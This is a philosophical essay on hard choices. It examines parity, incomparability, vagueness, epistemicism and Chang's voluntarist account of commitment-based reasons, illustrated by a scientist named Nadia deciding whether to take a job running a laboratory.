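The point about the coin is persuasive, but it counts only against equality, which the small improvement argument had already ruled out. The point about plumping counts against Raz only if incomparability puts a choice outside the scope of reason, and he denies that it does. Pairing relations with responses doesn't settle the matter, since the same response might be appropriate for two different relations.

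Boot argues that parity and Raz's incomparability call for the same response. If Nadia's jobs are on a par, her reasons permit her to take either job without requiring her to choose one over the other, and it still matters which she takes. The same is true if the jobs are incomparable in Raz's sense.

Chang tries to find a practical difference in *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), where she distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible". As Boot reports the argument, a person may choose either of two equally good options regardless of what she has chosen before, but if the options are on a par, what she may choose depends on her earlier choices. This would stop Nadia from accepting £61,000, changing her mind and then accepting £60,000. Boot replies that Nadia would have the same reason to remember her earlier choices if the jobs were incomparable. He seems right, since she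 would lose the same £1,000. If parity makes a difference to what Nadia can do, the difference must come from commitment.

### When either preference is permissible

Joshua Gert proposed a different way to understand parity, based on the preferences a person may reasonably have. In his model, each option has a range of permissible strengths of preference, and one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Value relations* (2008), likes the basic idea but considers the ranges inadequate. Chang offers a mathematical proof that such ranges cannot represent parity.

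An example with four desserts is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that cream improves a pie and mint improves a sorbet, but the pie with cream is not better than the plain sorbet, and the sorbet with mint is not better than the plain pie. Let the plain pie's range run from 4 to 6. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie, so its range must start above 6. It is not better than the plain sorbet, so the plain sorbet's range must also reach above 6. The sorbet with mint is better than the plain sorbet, so its range must start higher still. The sorbet with mint is therefore better than the plain pie, because its whole range lies above the pie's. This contradicts the supposition.

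Rabinowicz replaces the ranges with a set of permissible rankings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. This account can handle the desserts. One person may rank the pie with cream first, the plain pie second and the sorbet last, while another may put the sorbet first, then the pie with cream, then the plain pie. Both must rank the pie with cream above the plain pie, but they may disagree about the sorbet.

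On this view, if they were in Nadia's position, her brother could reasonably prefer to move and her closest colleague to stay. Neither would have to think the other mistaken, but both would be mistaken if they preferred the £60,000 offer to the same job at £61,000.

Rabinowicz's account allows for many more relations than Chang's four. A person can prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. Each value relation corresponds to a different set of permissible responses, and at least one of the four must be permissible, which leaves 15 possible relations. Parity covers four of them, because it requires both preferences to be permissible but leaves open whether indifference and the lack of any attitude are. Rabinowicz regards the 15 relations as logical possibilities and accepts that some may never occur. He later answered objections to this model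 in *Value Relations Revisited* by starting from how strongly a person favours each option separately and deriving preferences from those degrees of favouring.

Rabinowicz thinks parity is compatible with the usual division of preferences into preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent. Johan Gustafsson disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Chang's case for parity also applies to preferences. Someone may prefer neither the pie nor the sorbet, and if adding cream does not make her prefer the pie, she was not indifferent between them. A chain of slightly worse pies, ending with one she clearly likes less than the sorbet, would then suggest that she does have some comparative attitude to the original pair. If Chang's argument works for values, it seems to establish a fourth kind of preference too, which would make Rabinowicz's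 list incomplete. But a critic who rejects the chaining argument for values can also reject it for preferences, and still accept that reason often permits either preference.

### Degrees of agreement

Even when either preference between two options is permissible, far more of the permissible rankings may favour one than the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Plausibly neither was, and they were not equal. It is perhaps a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, who lacked Bach's range, and easier still over Schumann. Einstein was simply a greater genius than Salieri.

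Hájek and Rabinowicz measure how commensurable two items are by the proportion of permissible rankings that put one above the other. These rankings typically differ because people may reasonably weight the relevant criteria differently. If every permissible ranking puts Einstein first, he is the greater genius. If nearly all do, he is "almost better", and if the rankings are more evenly divided, the two are further from being commensurable. They use "incommensurable" in Raz's sense, but treat it as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no category.

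This also suggests why each step in Chang's chain seems harmless. Every permissible ranking puts Mozart above Talentlessi. As the sculptors improve, more rankings put the sculptor above Mozart, but a single small improvement may change very few of them. Mozart stops being better as soon as one permissible ranking puts the sculptor first, even though little has changed at that point. A person can accept this explanation without accepting Chang's second premise.

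The relation "almost better than" can be circular. Suppose 100 options are arranged in a circle and there are 100 permissible rankings, each starting one place further round than the last. Every option ranks above the next in 99 of the 100 rankings, so each is almost better than the next, all the way round. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this feature against an argument of Derek Parfit's. Parfit imagined a series of populations, each much larger than the one before but with slightly worse lives. If each is better than the last, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Hájek and Rabinowicz say that some steps in the series are only almost improvements, so the conclusion does not follow. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*,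 call this proposal a step forward but argue that it can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only "at great cost".

For a single choice such as Nadia's, it is hard to decide which rankings to count. A ranking that gives no weight to her daughter is presumably not permissible, but people will disagree about how little weight is too little, and the proportion of rankings that favors each option depends on where they draw the line. If nearly every ranking she could reasonably accept puts staying first, that is worth knowing before she decides, but it does not make moving a mistake.

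## The poet and the novelist: vagueness, ignorance and rough equality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Derek Parfit's version of Raz's two careers. Two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. The judges find the First Poet no better and no worse than the Novelist, and they rank the Second Poet a little above the First. They need not rank the Second Poet above the Novelist too, so by the small improvement argument, the First Poet and the Novelist are not exactly equal. Parfit suggested that the two are instead "roughly equal", meaning that neither is worse than the other and that something better than one need not be better than the other.

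People also use "roughly equal" for a small difference in value, or for a choice that hardly matters. Parfit meant neither, so Nadia's jobs could be roughly equal in his sense even though a great deal depends on which she takes. He later preferred to speak of imprecision. He thought that if one painful ordeal is longer and another more intense, there may be no precise truth about which is worse. He said that this imprecision "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", and denied that it was due to vague concepts or ignorance, or that it was a kind of vagueness in the world itself.

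The difference between rough equality and parity is less clear. Chang takes Parfit to mean that one writer is better but nobody can say by how much. This is hard to reconcile with Parfit's statement that neither is worse. Without that reading, it is hard to think of a pair that Parfit would call roughly equal but Chang would not call on a par.

### Borderline cases of "better"

Broome thinks all these are cases of vagueness. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he holds one option fixed and varies the other. In Nadia's case, her present job stays the same and the laboratory's salary varies. At £150,000 moving is definitely better, and at £30,000 it definitely is not. Raz and Broome can agree that at some salaries in between, neither job is definitely better. But Raz would say that at £60,000 the claims that moving is better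 and that staying is better are both false, whereas Broome would say that neither claim is true or false.

Broome explains vagueness in terms of "sharpenings", which are ways of making a vague word precise. On one sharpening of "a better life for Nadia", moving might be better only above a salary of £55,000, and on another, only above £85,000. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. Every sharpening sets some threshold above which moving is better, so it is definitely true that there is a threshold, even though no particular salary is definitely the threshold.

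This offers a way out of the small improvement argument, whose first premise is that neither job is better. Elson points out that someone who is "not determinately tall" may be a borderline case, unlike someone who is "determinately not tall". Likewise, if Nadia can say only that neither job is determinately better, she hasn't established the premise.

### The collapsing principle

Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability. He relied on the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B. The reasoning is that if there is some case for calling A better and none for calling B better, A must be better.

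Suppose Raz is right, and that at every salary from £55,000 to £90,000 neither job is better and they are not equally good. Because "better" is vague, this range has no sharp upper end. At £92,000, say, it is borderline whether moving is better. But staying is definitely not better at £92,000, since it is not better even at £90,000. The collapsing principle then implies that moving is definitely better at £92,000, so the case is not borderline. The same reasoning applies to any borderline salary just above the range. Either "better" is not vague, which is very hard to believe, or there is no such range.

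The principle has not held up well against criticism. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson argues that it is "either false or empty". In a counterexample that Broome now accepts, Elson prefers to holiday in large countries but doesn't care how large they are, or how small the others are. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline.

1. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France. France is not definitely not better than Ireland, because it is not definitely not large. By the principle, France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large.
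2. France is definitely not better than China, and China is not definitely not better than France. By the principle, China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

Broome replies that Elson's preference is "highly contrived" and that the principle may still hold in common cases. But Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample about weight that is not contrived. As sculptors solder a bronze crown onto a statue, there is a moment when it is borderline whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The principle implies that the statue is then heavier than the original bronze but lighter than that bronze and the crown together, as if it included only some of the crown. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, argues that the principle can allow borderline cases, but he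 also finds the principle implausible.

Broome now puts more weight on a different argument. If £60,000 and £61,000 both fall within Raz's range, the two offers compare with staying in the same way. Broome thinks the higher offer should come closer to being better than staying. Vagueness explains how it can, because the higher offer is better than staying on more of the sharpenings. He admits that this argument is inconclusive. Hájek and Rabinowicz use proportions of permissible rankings, which would also put the higher offer closer, without any appeal to vagueness. Vagueness and incommensurability may both exist, and *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) presents a model that allows both.

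A simpler argument for the vagueness account doesn't rely on the collapsing principle. Everyone already has reason to accept that "better" is vague. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that this vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about these choices. If so, there is less reason to believe in a further kind of relation between options.

### Changing one's mind at a cost

Broome also uses vagueness to judge the case in which Nadia gives up £61,000 to stay and then accepts £60,000 to move. On any sharpening where moving for £61,000 is not better than staying, staying is better than moving for £60,000. So on every sharpening at least one of her decisions was wrong. Broome concludes that she has definitely done something wrong, although there is usually no answer as to which decision it was. He thinks this verdict is right and that incommensurability cannot yield it.

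Chang thinks this verdict is wrong. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, she imagines an Easy World where people always see correctly whether one option is better or the two are equal. Reasons would determine every career and marriage, and people would only have to follow them. She argues that hard choices leave people free to change direction, even if they lose something by doing so. The example does not clearly favour either philosopher. Nadia may have made no mistake if she changed her mind after a long talk with her daughter, but she seems to have made one if she simply forgot about the first offer.

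Chang also repeats the point she made with Jack's two piles, that stipulation settles borderline cases but not hard ones, using an example in which little is at stake. A teacher can't decide whether Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's, so she declares that it is. Which painting is more beautiful is still an open question, and anxiety about the stakes can't explain why, since so little depends on the answer. In *Hard Choices*, Chang adds that if it were indeterminate what a person should do, that person could rationally decide however she liked, and the choice would no longer be hard.

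Elson argues that if vagueness is the explanation, these choices tell us little about human agency. People still act on what they take to be their strongest reasons, but it is often indeterminate which reasons those are. He compares Nadia's position to walking past a row of men, each a millimetre taller than the last, and having to say whether each one is tall. Nobody could criticise you for switching from "no" to "yes" at one borderline man rather than another. Likewise, whichever job Nadia takes, no critic could truly say that she definitely ought to have taken the other. Elson sees no need to give the will the larger role that Raz does, or to accept Chang's view that people can create reasons by committing to an option.

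Elson still has to explain why Nadia would lie awake over the decision. One reason is that deliberation has benefits as well as drawbacks. He kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding what seemed to be the best one, because he wanted to be surer. But he wouldn't use a notebook and scales to choose between two bunches of bananas, even if one was riper and the other bigger. Another reason is that vagueness is itself puzzling. If you had to pick the shortest tall man in a crowded room, and each extra millimetre cost you £1, you would probably hesitate even though no borderline choice was definitely better than another.

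This explains why people go on thinking, but it does not fully answer Chang. Once you have picked your man, there is nothing more to find out about whether he is tall. But if Nadia decided that "a better life" meant a better life over the next two years, she might still wonder whether that was the right meaning.

### A ranking that always exists

Epistemicists think that a ranking exists even where nobody can detect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they include Forrester (2022). Their view can be combined with the vagueness account. Some philosophers hold that even vague words have sharp borders that nobody can find. On that view, a borderline case of "better" has a ranking too. Donald Regan defends comparability for "good" in the philosopher G. E. Moore's sense, arguing from what practical reason requires.

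Dorr and colleagues use the logic of comparative words to defend Comparability, the principle that if a word such as "good" applies to two things at all, one of them is at least as good as the other. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds valid, and it still does when "good" is replaced with an invented adjective whose meaning nobody knows. But if the papers could be incommensurable, the first part could be true and the second false. If Raz is right about Nadia, she can say that moving isn't as good as staying and that staying isn't as good as moving, which sounds like a contradiction.

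In one apparent exception, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that "as edifying and entertaining as" makes two comparisons, whereas "better" makes only one. They also argue from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Risberg and Carlsson respond to that argument in *In defense of value incomparability* (2024).

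Chang thinks people assume the trichotomy thesis without reflection. If so, the inference may sound valid because speakers share the assumption. Even so, anyone who sides with Raz or Chang has to reject a very natural way of talking. Broome does not have to, because Comparability requires only that one of the three relations (better, worse or equally good) holds, and it may still be vague which one does.

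Chang has two replies to those who appeal to ignorance. The first is that people have authority over how things taste to them. If an improvement to a dessert is too slight to notice, she suggests a larger one, with two dollops of cream and a pinch of cinnamon. People have the same authority over some important choices, such as one between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, when all that matters is which hurts less.

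Her second reply is that people need only practical certainty, not knowledge. If you are sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights, it is irrational to go home and check. You would need to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in a locked car. In the same way, Chang says, you can be practically certain that neither option is better and that they are not equal. But this shows only that it can be reasonable to act on such a belief, and a reasonable belief may be false. Nadia's decision also affects three people for years, so she would need to be very sure.

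### Do people make these judgements?

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether people make the three judgements that the small improvement argument depends on. They asked 99 people recruited online to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 42 said that neither was better or worse. When the legal career came with two extra holidays, 33 of the 42 gave the same answer. Of those 33, 20 also said that the legal career was better with the holidays than without them, so 20 of the 99 made all three judgements.

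Another 97 people compared careers at two similar law firms. Of those who at first favoured neither firm, 85% chose the one offering extra holidays. People therefore do respond differently to the two kinds of choice. Surprisingly, 13 of the 33 did not say the improved legal career was better than the original.

The same researchers, Reuter and Messerli, looked into this in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), where participants named their own pairs of drinks, events, courses or countries. The table covers only people who answered "neither" both before and after the improvement.

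| Year | Choice | Improvement | Share who ranked the improved option above the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Lawyer or artist | Two additional holidays | 61% |
| 2016 | Friends or sport once a week | $1 | 71% |
| 2017 | Two drinks | 5% discount | 29% |
| 2017 | Two events | 5% discount | 21% |
| 2017 | Two courses of study | 5% discount | 59% |
| 2017 | Two countries for a year | $1 a week | 33% |
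| 2017 | Two countries for 25 years | $1 a week | 52% |

Reuter and Messerli conclude that most people make the third judgement only when the choice is important. The result for friends and sport does not fit this conclusion well, and the difference between one year and 25 years was not statistically significant at the usual level. When they asked a separate group only the third question, at least 85% preferred the discounted option in each case. People seem to see easily that a discount is an improvement, but many stop saying so after answering "neither" twice.

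The limited choice of answers is a bigger problem. Participants could say only "better", "worse" or "neither better nor worse". Someone who thought that one career was better but couldn't tell which, or that there was no definite answer, would probably have chosen the third. Messerli and Reuter doubt that ignorance explains the results, because people still favoured neither career after one was improved by adding two holidays. But that improvement is unlikely to help someone who can't tell which career is better.

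They also tried to test for incomparability. They asked 71 people who favoured neither law nor architecture how many extra holidays would settle their choice, and the average was about nine. They reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would be choosing based on the holidays, so those who cared more about holidays would need fewer. They found no such correlation and took this as evidence that people can compare the careers. But Raz can accept that a large enough improvement makes one career better, so his view does not clearly predict the correlation.

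The 2017 experiments also bear on Chang's claim that tossing a coin is inappropriate in a hard choice. About half of those facing a hard choice between courses of study thought a coin toss would be appropriate, roughly the same share as among people whom a small discount could sway. In the choice of country, 75% of all participants accepted a coin toss when the choice was for one year, and 50% when it was for 25 years. A survey cannot refute Chang's claim, which is about what people should do, but she can't defend it by assuming that everyone finds a coin toss absurd.

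### What the assistant could truthfully tell Nadia

Suppose Nadia has found out all she can and asks the assistant whether one job is better. If Parfit is right, the assistant could truthfully tell her that neither job is better and that knowing more would not change this. If Broome is right, that statement is not true, and the assistant should say that there is no definite answer. If Forrester is right, it should say that either one job is better or they are exactly equal, but it can't tell which.

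The accounts also differ about whether Nadia makes a mistake if she turns down £61,000 and then accepts £60,000. On the vagueness and ignorance accounts, at least one of those decisions was a mistake, while on Chang's account she may have made no mistake, even though she loses £1,000 a year. The assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute to warn Nadia about the loss before she turns down the first offer.

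## Law or philosophy: settling a choice by committing

If Nadia's two jobs are on a par, she still has to take one of them. In *Hard Choices*, Chang explains how someone might make such a choice, using the example of becoming a lawyer or a philosopher. Law would give you the financial security you crave, philosophy would give you a life of intellectual excitement, and the two are on a par in how good a career each would be for you. Chang thinks you can put your will behind one of these features, such as financial security. This creates a new reason to become a lawyer, and you may then have most reason to become one, although you didn't before.

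Chang calls this view hybrid voluntarism. Voluntarists hold that the will can be a source of reasons, and her version is a hybrid because she thinks only some reasons come from the will. The rest are given reasons, which a person has independently of any act of will. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang borrows Parfit's example of someone facing a snake in the grass, who has a reason to stay perfectly still and discovers this reason rather than inventing it. A will-based reason exists only because a person has committed to something. Most philosophers recognise only given reasons, so they think being rational consists in discovering your reasons and responding to them. Chang objects that this leaves people no part in determining what they have most reason to do.

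### Committing and drifting

Nadia might commit to running her own laboratory. The laboratory was already a given reason to move, and on Chang's view her commitment would make it a will-based reason as well.

A person can commit to something without telling anyone, whereas a promise needs somebody to accept it. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, illustrates the difference with the plot of a romantic comedy. Jack, a carefree bachelor, has to resolve that Jill is "the one" before she boards a plane to the Amazon. He promises to love and cherish her later, at the wedding. He could sincerely make that promise without the earlier resolve, just as he might promise to meet her for lunch, but it would ring hollow. A commitment need not be conscious. After a few years with someone, you may realise that you would give him a kidney, though you never decided that he mattered so much.

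People can also drift into an option, taking it intentionally but without committing to anything about it. Someone may go into law because it is the path of least resistance or because it will please her parents, without committing to either of these things. Chang says law schools are "populated with drifters". She does not think they are irrational, since their given reasons permitted either career. Nadia would be drifting if she turned down the laboratory because moving house seemed too much trouble, without committing to that or to anything else about her present job.

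Nobody watching Nadia could tell whether she had committed or drifted. Chang thinks the difference lies in what she would have reason to do afterwards and what kind of person she would have made herself. Two people with the same given reasons can commit to different things and so come to have different reasons. People can commit or drift in small choices too. A fashion model may commit to a hairstyle, whereas Chang suspects that most of her readers drifted into theirs.

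### From a commitment to a reason

Chang's first argument for will-based reasons, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, is about deliberation. She imagines someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and as a trapeze artist. This person has pictured herself writing articles and swinging under the big top, has asked people whose judgement she respects, and is practically certain that her reasons don't settle the matter. It still seems sensible for her to keep deliberating, and she may conclude that she has most reason to choose one career. If deliberation could only uncover existing reasons, she would be wasting her time, so Chang suggests that it can also create them.

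Elson attributes most such hesitation to vagueness and the ordinary benefits of thinking, and replies with the example of a prisoner who must wait an hour before he can escape. The prisoner is rightly certain that hitting a guard with a flowerpot is better than locking him in the bathroom, so he does not need to create a reason for choosing it. He can still sensibly go over the decision again to reassure himself and plan for what might go wrong. People who keep deliberating are therefore not necessarily creating reasons.

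Chang's main argument starts from what a commitment is. It has three steps:

1. To commit to something is to will it to be a reason, which is different from believing, wanting or intending anything.
2. Anyone who wills something to be a reason presupposes that she can create a reason by doing so.
3. There is no plausible principle on which a person gets a given reason by doing something that presupposes she can create reasons.

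She concludes that if commitments change people's reasons, they do so by being the source of new reasons and not by triggering given ones.

Chang reaches the first step by elimination. Suppose you commit to Harry, your partner. Your commitment can't be a belief that the relationship is especially valuable, because you can decide to commit but can't simply decide to believe something. It can't be a desire either, because you can't decide to want something, and an unhappy wife may be committed to a husband she has no desire to be with. You can decide to intend something, but intentions don't explain the reasons that commitments give you. Intending to cut off your thumb at noon, for example, gives you no reason to do it. Chang therefore treats willing something to be a reason as an activity of its own kind, which she deliberately leaves undefined.

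For the second step, Chang compares willing with stipulating what a word means. You might stipulate that "glig" means "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" so that you have a word for the philosophy papers you want to teach. Stipulating makes sense only if you can give a word a meaning by doing it, and Chang thinks that willing something to be a reason likewise makes sense only if you can create a reason by doing it.

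The third step depends on the difference between triggering a reason and being its source. If you punch someone in the nose, you have a reason to make amends, but you did not create that reason by an act of will. Under a moral principle, people who punch others should make amends, and your punch made that principle apply to you. Promises work the same way. Chang thinks commitments cannot work this way, because the principle would have to be something like "If you try to create a reason, which you can't do, then you have a reason." A person who knew that she could not create reasons could never commit to anything. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang argues more broadly that social norms, moral principles, human interests and values all fail to explain how people can create reasons by willing.

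The third step is less secure than the first two. A king might believe that his decrees are law simply because he issues them, when in fact his country's constitution makes them law. He would be mistaken about where his authority comes from, but his decrees would still be law. Similarly, a moral principle might make people's commitments give them reasons, even if they were mistaken about where those reasons came from. Chang can reply that a king who understood the constitution could go on issuing decrees, whereas someone who understood such a principle could no longer commit. That reply works only if committing involves the presupposition in the second step.

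Her conclusion also depends on the claim that a private resolve can change a person's reasons, which a critic could deny while accepting all three steps. Chang supports this claim by appealing to how things strike people. If Harry is in hospital while you are dating casually, his full bedpan seems to be the nurses' problem, but once you have committed to him, it strikes you as a reason to empty it yourself. But how things strike you could change without your reasons changing. Chang also says that commitments usually lead to further given reasons. If Nadia tells the laboratory she is coming and it turns away another candidate, she has a reason to go that can be explained without a theory of the will. Testing the claim therefore requires a commitment that nobody else knows about and that she has not yet acted on, and in that case it is hard to be confident that her reasons have changed.

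### What a commitment cannot do

If people could create reasons at will, they might create terrible ones. The philosopher Gerald Cohen objected that, under an earlier form of voluntarism, a Mafioso could give himself most reason to shoot off his rival's kneecaps.

Chang answers that given reasons take priority in two ways. First, a person can create a will-based reason only when her given reasons have "run out". This happens when they do not favour either option and are not equally strong, or when they favour one option but it is indeterminate by how much. Second, if her given reasons favour one option, a will-based reason can never give her most reason to choose the other. In Chang's example, Harry needs a kidney, and you are an oncologist close to developing a cancer vaccine. The anaesthetic would dull the creativity you need, so you have most reason to keep your kidney, though it is indeterminate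 by how much. If you commit to Harry, you have more reason to donate than before, but still most reason not to. Likewise, the Mafioso's commitment can at most narrow the gap in strength between his reasons for each option.

Elson compares given reasons to the fences of a playground, within which people may do as they like. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, worries about what this freedom allows. In Chang's example, Jane faces a hard choice between banking and painting. Schaab imagines that she commits to the fact that, as a banker, she could disappoint poor people who apply for loans. Becoming a banker is not immoral in itself and her given reasons don't rule it out, so on Chang's view this ugly consideration could give her most reason to become one.

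Chang does rule out some commitments. She says you could not will the fact that you are wearing red shoes to be a reason to give Harry a kidney, because logically it can't count in favour of doing so. Schaab doubts that logic excludes this, and suspects that Chang is relying on intuitions about given reasons. A simple repair would be to let people commit only to features that already count in an option's favour. That would exclude the red shoes and the disappointed applicants but still allow Nadia to commit to her laboratory. It fits the bedpan case less well, since Chang holds that the bedpan gave you no special reason before you committed.

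These limits also make it hard for Nadia to know whether a commitment has worked. At £30,000, staying would clearly be better, so no commitment could give her most reason to move. If the epistemicists are right, staying may also be better at £60,000 without her being able to tell. She might then commit to the laboratory, feel she had settled the matter, and still have most reason to stay.

Commitment may not require parity. In her 2013 paper, Chang's definition of "running out" covers incomparable options as well as options on a par, although she adds in a note that there are good reasons to think only parity qualifies. If Nadia could also commit when her jobs were incomparable, commitment would not give parity the practical importance that Boot found lacking. Someone could agree with Raz that the jobs are incomparable and with Chang that Nadia can settle the choice by committing.

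### Reasons from nothing

Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone tries to give herself a reason merely by deciding that she has one. Chang accepts that intentions can't create reasons this way, as the thumb example shows, so she needs to explain why commitments can.

Elson contrasts commitments with promises. If he promises to give you £10, he gains a reason to pay you, which is easy to explain because his promise changed the facts. On Chang's view, people can change which facts are reasons without changing the facts themselves. Elson grants that her limits on this power rule out creating reasons to commit murder. But those limits do little to reassure anyone who doubts that people have the power at all.

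Chang may also seem to make the mistake she accuses Raz of. She objected that if wanting one of two desserts already counted in the comparison, it could not count again to break the deadlock. Financial security was likewise already a reason to become a lawyer, so one may ask why committing to it should add anything. Chang answers that reasons differ in their source as well as their content. Law's high pay can be one reason because of what money does for a life, and a second reason because you have put your will behind it. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that the will is a source of reasons, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

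A will-based reason may also be too weak to settle the choice. If Nadia's jobs are on a par, an extra £1,000 gives her another reason to move but does not make moving better than staying, and it is not obvious why a will-based reason would do more. Chang says only that a commitment "may" give a person most reason to choose an option. If Nadia's will also determines how strong the new reason is, she can settle any choice between options on a par, but she comes close to simply decreeing that she ought to move. If something else determines its strength, she might commit wholeheartedly to the laboratory and find that the two jobs are still on a par.

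### Choosing what to commit to

Nadia could commit to the laboratory or to living near her mother, and Chang thinks no reason guides her towards one commitment rather than the other. Given reasons may show that it is worth committing to something instead of tossing a coin, because committing would give her some control over what she has most reason to do. But Chang considers it misguided to ask "Why will this rather than that?", just as it would be misguided to ask what reason you have to stipulate one meaning for "glig" rather than another.

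The comparison is not entirely convincing. The teacher who invented "glig" wanted a word for papers worth assigning, which looks like a good reason for the meaning she gave it. Chang distinguishes reasons for assessing an activity from reasons that guide it, and could reply that the teacher's purpose shows only that her stipulation was useful. Even so, people who agonise over a career seem to be looking for guidance. Someone might spend weeks asking herself whether her work or her family deserves her commitment, and be dismayed to learn that there was nothing to find out.

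Rationalists made a similar complaint about Raz, who holds that people choose among eligible options by an act of will. On his account, Nadia takes a job without having most reason to take it. Chang instead holds that Nadia commits to a reason without having most reason to commit to it, and then takes the job she has most reason to take. Nadia can then truthfully say that she acted on her strongest reasons. But if her mother asks why she committed to the laboratory and not to living nearby, Nadia can say no more than she could on Raz's account.

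One of the hard choices in Chang's 2012 paper is close to Nadia's. A single parent has been offered a dream job in another city, but the children are happy where they are and their lives would be less good if the family moved. It may seem high-handed for the parent to settle this choice by an act of will. Chang can answer that the children's interests are among the parent's given reasons, which a commitment cannot override. The reason the parent creates also applies only to the parent. Chang argues that if people could will reasons for one another, you could will that Harry's need was not a reason for me while I willed that it was, and my reasons would contradict each other. So nobody else, including an AI assistant, could make Nadia's commitment for her.

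### What a commitment binds

Chang holds that a person can end a commitment as easily as make one. You can commit to building a life with George, who has been a casual fling until now, and undo that commitment a moment later if you can no longer put yourself behind his needs. Chang notes that people call this getting cold feet.

Committing differs from what decision theorists call resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts a plan in light of what she has done before and then treats it as binding. A commitment need not depend on the past, and it does not bind you in the future. Ending one can still have bad consequences, but they come from what you did because of the commitment. If you promised to marry George, you may owe him alimony. A teenager who has committed to a pop star from afar can stop whenever she likes and owe him nothing.

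Schaab thinks this freedom undermines the whole account, because a person must be able to fail to act on a reason. Suppose Nadia commits to the laboratory and then turns down the job. If turning it down ends the commitment, she no longer has the will-based reason, so she can't have gone against it. The laboratory may blame her for letting it down, but letting it down is a different failing from not doing what she had committed to do.

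Chang's own examples suggest a reply. She mentions a middle-aged man who is committed to his morning exercises although he has no desire to do them. If he stays in bed one Tuesday and feels guilty, we would naturally say that he is still committed and has failed to live up to his commitment. Schaab argues that Chang has not explained why deciding to stay in bed would not itself end the commitment, but the man's guilt is some evidence that it hasn't. The more serious difficulty is that a will-based reason counts against staying in bed only while he remains committed, so he could avoid the failure by withdrawing his commitment a moment before the alarm rings.

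Drawing on Stephen Darwall's account of obligation, Schaab suggests that committing means holding yourself accountable. If Arnold is standing on Bella's foot, Bella has the authority to demand that he move, which gives him a reason to move. Someone who commits makes this kind of demand on herself and owes it to herself to comply. Ignoring a demand is different from being released from it, which explains how she could break a commitment she still has. But this account turns commitments into obligations, so Nadia could reproach herself for breaking one even if her mother fell ill and she was right to come home. And if Nadia has the authority to make the demand, she presumably has the authority to drop it, so on Schaab's account her commitment does not do much more to keep her at the laboratory.

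### Settling without will-based reasons

Other philosophers explain how people settle such choices without supposing that the will is a source of reasons. Michael Bratman gives a central role to intentions and to policies, which are general intentions, such as to refuse a second drink whenever you have to drive home. Some policies concern how to deliberate. Nadia could adopt a policy of treating her scientific independence as especially important when she thinks about work.

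Chang considers whether a commitment might be a policy of this kind and rejects the idea with a dilemma. If a consideration is not a reason, a policy of treating it as one is a kind of pretence, which a perfectly rational person would avoid. If it is already a reason, the policy does not explain why it is one. This shows that policies do not create reasons, but Nadia may not need them to. Her independence is already a reason to move, and if the jobs are on a par, her given reasons do not require her to put it second. She can give it priority without pretence, and so decide what to do without creating a reason to do it.

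Such a policy may also last longer than one of Chang's commitments. According to Chang, Bratman thinks norms of rationality call for stable intentions, so having formed an intention can be a reason not to reconsider it. Nadia's policy would then give her a reason not to reopen the question whenever she had a bad week, even though it gave her no new reason to prefer the laboratory.

In Floyd's description of Raz's view, goals work more slowly. If Nadia adopted the goal of building up a laboratory, her reasons to pursue it would come from its worth and from what she had invested in it, not from an act of will.

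The three accounts differ most about what changes just after a person commits. Suppose Nadia resolves on Monday to run the laboratory and has told nobody by Tuesday. On Raz's account, she has only slightly more reason to move than she had on Sunday. On Bratman's, she has some reason not to reopen the question. On Chang's, she may already have most reason to move. Readers who share Chang's sense that resolving can make an option the right one will prefer her account. But Bratman and Raz explain most of what resolving would do for Nadia, and they don't assume that people can create reasons at will.

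### Moving away and coming back

The accounts also give Nadia different advice if she regrets her choice. Suppose she moves for £60,000 and has second thoughts after a month. Her old institute has filled her post but offers her another just like it at £50,000, £2,000 less than she used to earn. This post is clearly worse than her old one, but it is not worse than the laboratory job, so she goes back. At each step she took an option that was no worse than the alternative, yet she has ended up with her old life at a lower salary. She earned about £670 extra during the month away, which won't cover two house moves.

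The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a further step to puzzles of this kind. Suppose her original post falls vacant and she can have it back for a fee of £500. It pays £2,000 a year more than her current one, so it seems worth the fee. If she pays, she is back where she started, except that she has lost money, and she could repeat the cycle if the laboratory calls again.

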